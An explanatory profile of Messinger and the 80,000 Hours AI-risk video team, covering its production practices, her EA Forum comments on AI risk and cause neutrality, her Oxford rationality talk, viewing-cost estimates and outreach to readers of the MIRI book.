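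The team keeps working on its videos after release, especially on thumbnails, the small images people see before they click. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, each video gets dozens of them, most made after launch. YouTube shows competing versions to different viewers, and the team usually waits about six hours for the results to settle. The team found the winners hard to predict, and at least two of the three best thumbnails probably did not exist on launch day.

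The team has grown to ease these bottlenecks. 80,000 Hours reported in its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025 that two hires had doubled the video staff to four. Brooks, who had directed and edited the first two films, joined full-time, and Bergerson took over operations. Messinger wrote in January 2026 that averaging more than three months per video seemed bad to her because transformative AI might arrive soon. The third film took longer than that, partly because the team avoided releasing it over the holidays and partly because it was more ambitious. Afterwards the team planned to have Brooks, Floyd and an outside writer work on separate scripts at the same time.

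In May 2026 the team was producing a fourth video, with Brooks as creative lead. It is unclear whether that video has come out. The team was also advertising for a senior operations person who would report to Messinger. The role might include reaching viewers on the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat, setting up a community for viewers and developing a second channel.

80,000 Hours hired about 20 new staff in the first half of 2026, but the video team changed less. On 24 November 2026, the staff page listed the same four people on the team, with Messinger still Head of Video. Brooks's title was now Writer & Creative Producer, and the page listed nobody in the senior operations job advertised in May.

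## What has she said about AI risk and about explaining it to the public?

"I think I might die, because we don't have control of AI," Messinger (2026) wrote in a comment on the EA Forum, adding that the same might happen to the reader and everyone else, "potentially very very soon". The date comes from her reference in the comment to what doing the most good looks like "right now, on October 27, 2026". She was writing in a personal capacity, though she had let colleagues at 80,000 Hours suggest edits, and she warned that the comment would be more raw than usual.

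She was replying to a critic of 80,000 Hours, whose post she didn't name. Her answers suggest that the critic saw EA as a way of finding and thinking about the most effective ways to do good, thought 80,000 Hours had cut off other views of what those are, and found some of its concerns esoteric. Messinger said the post took no side on whether AI threatens human survival.

The critic's case doesn't depend on that question. People can believe that AI is the biggest problem and still want EA to keep comparing it with others, because they may be wrong and the comparing drew many of them in. Other writers had made similar arguments. In his 2025 essay *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Matt Reardon warned against treating AI safety as the highest good in itself and called 80,000 Hours' new focus perhaps the clearest example of the trend. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi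 Olvera objected that a movement which had funded bednets and cheap housing was now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. She wrote that many members don't believe this, including some who work on AI safety. A Forum user who works on other problems asked why people like them should take part at all if EA has already answered its own question.

Messinger agreed that EA is about asking how to do the most good, but thought it was surely also about doing it. She was glad for people to only ask the question, and mentioned that she sits on the board of an organisation called NEST, apparently as an example of supporting that. But she couldn't imagine being excited about an EA whose members saw the danger she described and didn't jump into action. She thought the post showed care for something she held very dear but was missing "a very serious mood".

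The complaint about mood doesn't rebut the post's argument. People can be frightened of AI and still think EA needs an organisation that compares problems, and those who aren't frightened have no reason to share the mood. Messinger partly allowed for this by inviting anyone who disputed her facts to argue about them.

She also denied that 80,000 Hours shuts out other views. She wrote that it has an opinion about what does the most good at the moment, and that it has published a ranked list of problems for over a decade. The menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, updated in September 2026, gives this some support. It lists seven "core problems", including factory farming, global health and climate change. But when 80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy in 2025, its priorities for the year were to understand AI better, explain the risks and connect people with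 jobs in the field. It promised to keep its older material accessible, a weaker commitment than continuing to develop it.

She said that she and the author simply disagreed about how to relate to esoteric concerns. She added that engineered pandemics and extreme power concentration were "potentially extremely extremely near to hand". As an example of extreme power concentration, she asked readers to imagine Donald Trump or another head of state, especially a dictator, with a superintelligent army. In an earlier comment, which she said she was not making on behalf of 80,000 Hours, she had looked for people to volunteer, fundraise or work full-time on preserving American democracy.

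### What the turn to AI costs

In what appears to be a follow-up comment, Messinger conceded much of the critic's case. She "basically" agreed that 80,000 Hours' switch to AI was a loss for cause-neutral EA, but thought it was right for the world. She associated this position with a comment by Reardon.

Cause neutrality means choosing which problem to work on by how much good you expect to do, without committing to one in advance. A cause-neutral organisation can therefore choose to focus on AI, and 80,000 Hours did so because it thought most of the very best ways to have an impact now involved AI. This is a loss for people who relied on it to keep comparing problems, and for people who had chosen a different problem but still found its advice useful.

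Messinger thought the real disagreement was about how severe and how close the danger is. She wrote that the critic's view would be harder to hold for someone who thought AI risk was imminent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that keeping EA broad brings benefits only after ten years, and brings none if AI has settled humanity's future by then. Someone who puts the chance of that at 80% should count only a fifth of the eventual benefit, while someone who puts it at 20% should count four-fifths. They could agree about everything else and still want 80,000 Hours to do different things.

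It is hard to tell where Messinger falls on that scale. In January 2026 she said that the video team did not have "super strong views on timelines" (when transformative AI will arrive), but she gave short timelines enough weight to want videos out faster. Her October comment is much more pessimistic but no more precise, because "might" and "potentially" could mean 5% or 50%. A percentage would have helped, given where she thinks the disagreement lies, and she had asked her pupils for one with every answer in their calibration quiz.

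The disagreement is also about more than timing, as she had recognised when she was still new to 80,000 Hours. She wrote then that the shift could turn out to be a mistake in several ways. It might put off part of the organisation's potential audience. 80,000 Hours might have misjudged the size of AI risk or of other problems. The shift might also harm EA in the long term by damaging its community and intellectual life, which she compared to "eating the seed corn". A critic thanked her and found her tone healthier than that of the official announcement, which the critic thought had missed the most obvious effects on the community.

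The worry about seed corn has some merit even if AI is coming soon, because people used to comparing problems may be the ones who notice that a plan for AI is going wrong. Messinger had raised a similar fear in a blog post, "What's the new question?". She asked what would stop EA from attracting a great deal of talent and then failing, so that the people who could have saved the world failed too "because we made all our mistakes correlate". She did not answer that question in her October comment.

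### The standard she set at Oxford

Messinger had herself expressed a view of EA close to the critic's. In her Oxford talk *What Rationality Can Do For EA*, given in about 2022, she said that EA was a question, "how do we do the most good", and not an answer. She wanted people to work with their best guesses but stay curious and able to change course.

In one exercise that dealt directly with AI, she asked her listeners to close their eyes and raise a hand if a thought made them uncomfortable. One thought was that AI safety might be by far the most important thing to worry about, even if it was weird, speculative or "bro-y". Another was that AI safety might not be that important relative to other things, and that EA was "shoveling tons of people into it" because it sounded good and they were impatient and arrogant. Listeners then chose a frightening thought, one of hers or their own, and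 spent about two minutes imagining what they would do if they were sure it was true, without trying to work out whether it was. The rationality community calls this a line of retreat. People who have seen that they could cope with an unwelcome answer should find it easier to look at the evidence.

By 2026 Messinger had clearly sided with the first thought. That is consistent with the exercise, which was meant to help people reach a view. The rawness of her later comment also has a precedent in her notes on the talk, where she wrote that she had been trying to take in emotionally how big the stakes were and was practising saying so in public.

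The talk sets a more awkward standard for her work on video. She warned against several habits, including "the desire to round off the complicated edges to be more persuasive". She immediately added, so as not to be a hypocrite, that this could be a hard call. She thought the trade-off was real and that people should make it, but they should do so knowingly and be able to justify where they drew the line.

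A storytelling channel has to make that trade-off constantly. Messinger has said that a script needs the right structure, high-level narratives, clear takeaways and "a good emotional arc", which leave little room for complications. Her team has been open about some of its choices, explaining on the Forum why it started with a scenario and which four points it wanted the first film to convey. But most people who find the film on YouTube won't have read that post. All four points also support the first of her two thoughts about AI safety, and none prompts viewers to consider the second.

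Reardon's complaint that the first film made no argument matters for the same reason. Viewers can check an argument for a weak step, but they can only judge whether a story seems plausible. The third film, with its full argument and stated disagreements, comes closer to the Oxford standard. The story still obscured the argument for the viewer who couldn't tell what the fictional AI was trying to achieve. Dramatising the argument might have been more of a problem for that viewer than simplifying it.

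### What a minute of viewing is worth

In about September 2025, shortly before the Grok video came out, Messinger responded on the Forum to a study of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels on YouTube. She had read all of it but had not yet thought deeply about the numbers. One question it raised was how much "subsequent viewer minutes" are worth, that is, whether the thirtieth minute someone watches does as much good as the first.

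The simplest measure of this kind ignores that question and divides the total time people spend watching by the cost of the video. With the figures Messinger later published for the AI 2027 film, that gives

1.4 million hours × 60 ÷ $160,000 = 525 minutes per dollar.

The same calculation for the Grok film gives about 144 minutes per dollar. The comparison is a little unfair to the Grok film, which had been out for only half as long when she published the figures.

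She had expected a drop. When someone said that one big video was a poor basis for predicting the channel's future, she strongly agreed and said to expect "a lot of regression to the mean". An extreme result is usually partly luck, so the next one tends to be more ordinary. She didn't want people to count the channel as having two videos at that point, because the other was just a trailer.

Messinger had no settled view on the value of the later minutes of a video, but gave several reasons why it is hard to judge. If the first five minutes do most of the good, nine five-minute videos would seem better than one 45-minute video. She doubted that this was a real option, because she thought a five-minute video wouldn't do very well on YouTube, whereas 45-minute videos have a niche. She saw choosing 20 minutes over 45 as more realistic.

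But she was not convinced that a shorter video would save much effort. Editing time grows with length, but her team is usually trying to tell a story, and some stories take 20 minutes while others take 45. The longer ones are not necessarily harder to make. She also thought a video's value lay partly in whether people remembered its overall message, which might depend on telling the story well.

Her point about effort is convincing, because the team spends about four weeks on a script before it films or edits anything. Her own figures raise a problem for her point about memory. People watched the 34-minute AI 2027 film for an average of about nine and a half minutes per view. At most about 28% of views could have lasted to the end, even if all the others stopped immediately. If the message depends on the whole story, most views ended before it was complete. Most would also have ended before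 any qualification that a scriptwriter saved for the last ten minutes.

Messinger suggested that comments, and analysis of what they say, could be another sign of how much and how well viewers engage. She later used comments to check whether YouTube had been disfavouring the team's work. She had some reason to suspect this, because the team had missed the site's "hype leaderboard", a ranking that depends on viewers' votes, despite having enough votes. But there were plenty of views and the ratio of views to comments was not unusual, so she doubted that YouTube was disfavouring the work much.

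She could not tell from comments or minutes watched whether the videos were reaching the right people. In 2025 the team was doing what she called "product validation", finding out whether it could make good videos. It was not focusing heavily on who watched them, and she looked forward to thinking more about the audience later. That order was reasonable, because a team needs to be able to hold people's attention before it can choose its audience.

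By January 2026 the team had shown that it could, but it still had no "end metric", a measure of the results it ultimately wants. "So we don't know how much impact we're having!" she wrote. She hoped to get clarity within a quarter or two and share it. Her Forum comments up to late October do not include such a metric.

The gap is large enough to change any verdict on the videos. If one view in 10,000 of the AI 2027 film eventually led someone into useful work on AI risk, that would be 890 people for $160,000, or about $180 each, which would be very cheap. If the rate was one in a million, it would be nine people at about $18,000 each. Both rates are hypothetical, but nothing Messinger has published rules out either. The film may also have done good without changing anyone's career, or done harm by leaving people with a confused idea of the problem.

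### Preparing for readers of the MIRI book

Before her team made its film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in the weeks before the book came out in 2025, Messinger asked on the Forum what organisations were doing about the readers who would soon come to them. She thought the book might be a very big deal and read by lots of people, though she based this mostly on "vibes": MIRI was trying hard, and the book had a lot of buzz, great blurbs and some billboards.

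She had seen a tweet saying that the book had about 5,000 pre-orders and that another 20,000 would make it a number one bestseller. A chatbot gave her a conservative estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 lifetime sales, an optimistic one of 40,000 to 60,000, and more than 100,000 if the book took off. She didn't know whether those figures were a lot. She called the question a major crux and asked for other people's views.

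She argued that if the book did bring in many people who wanted to help, the field would waste much of the opportunity unless it was ready for them. Groups such as BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, or MATS, which trains researchers, could repost MIRI's material and add a way to get involved. They could also ask MIRI to include their next steps on the book's website. Someone could build a page called "So you just read the MIRI book?" that collected resources and was easy to find in a search.

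The case for doing this was stronger than her sales estimates, because a web page costs little and would be useful even if the book sold only 20,000 copies. It could also supply some of the evidence her videos lacked, since an organisation can count how many people reach the page and sign up for a course, and later ask them what they went on to do.
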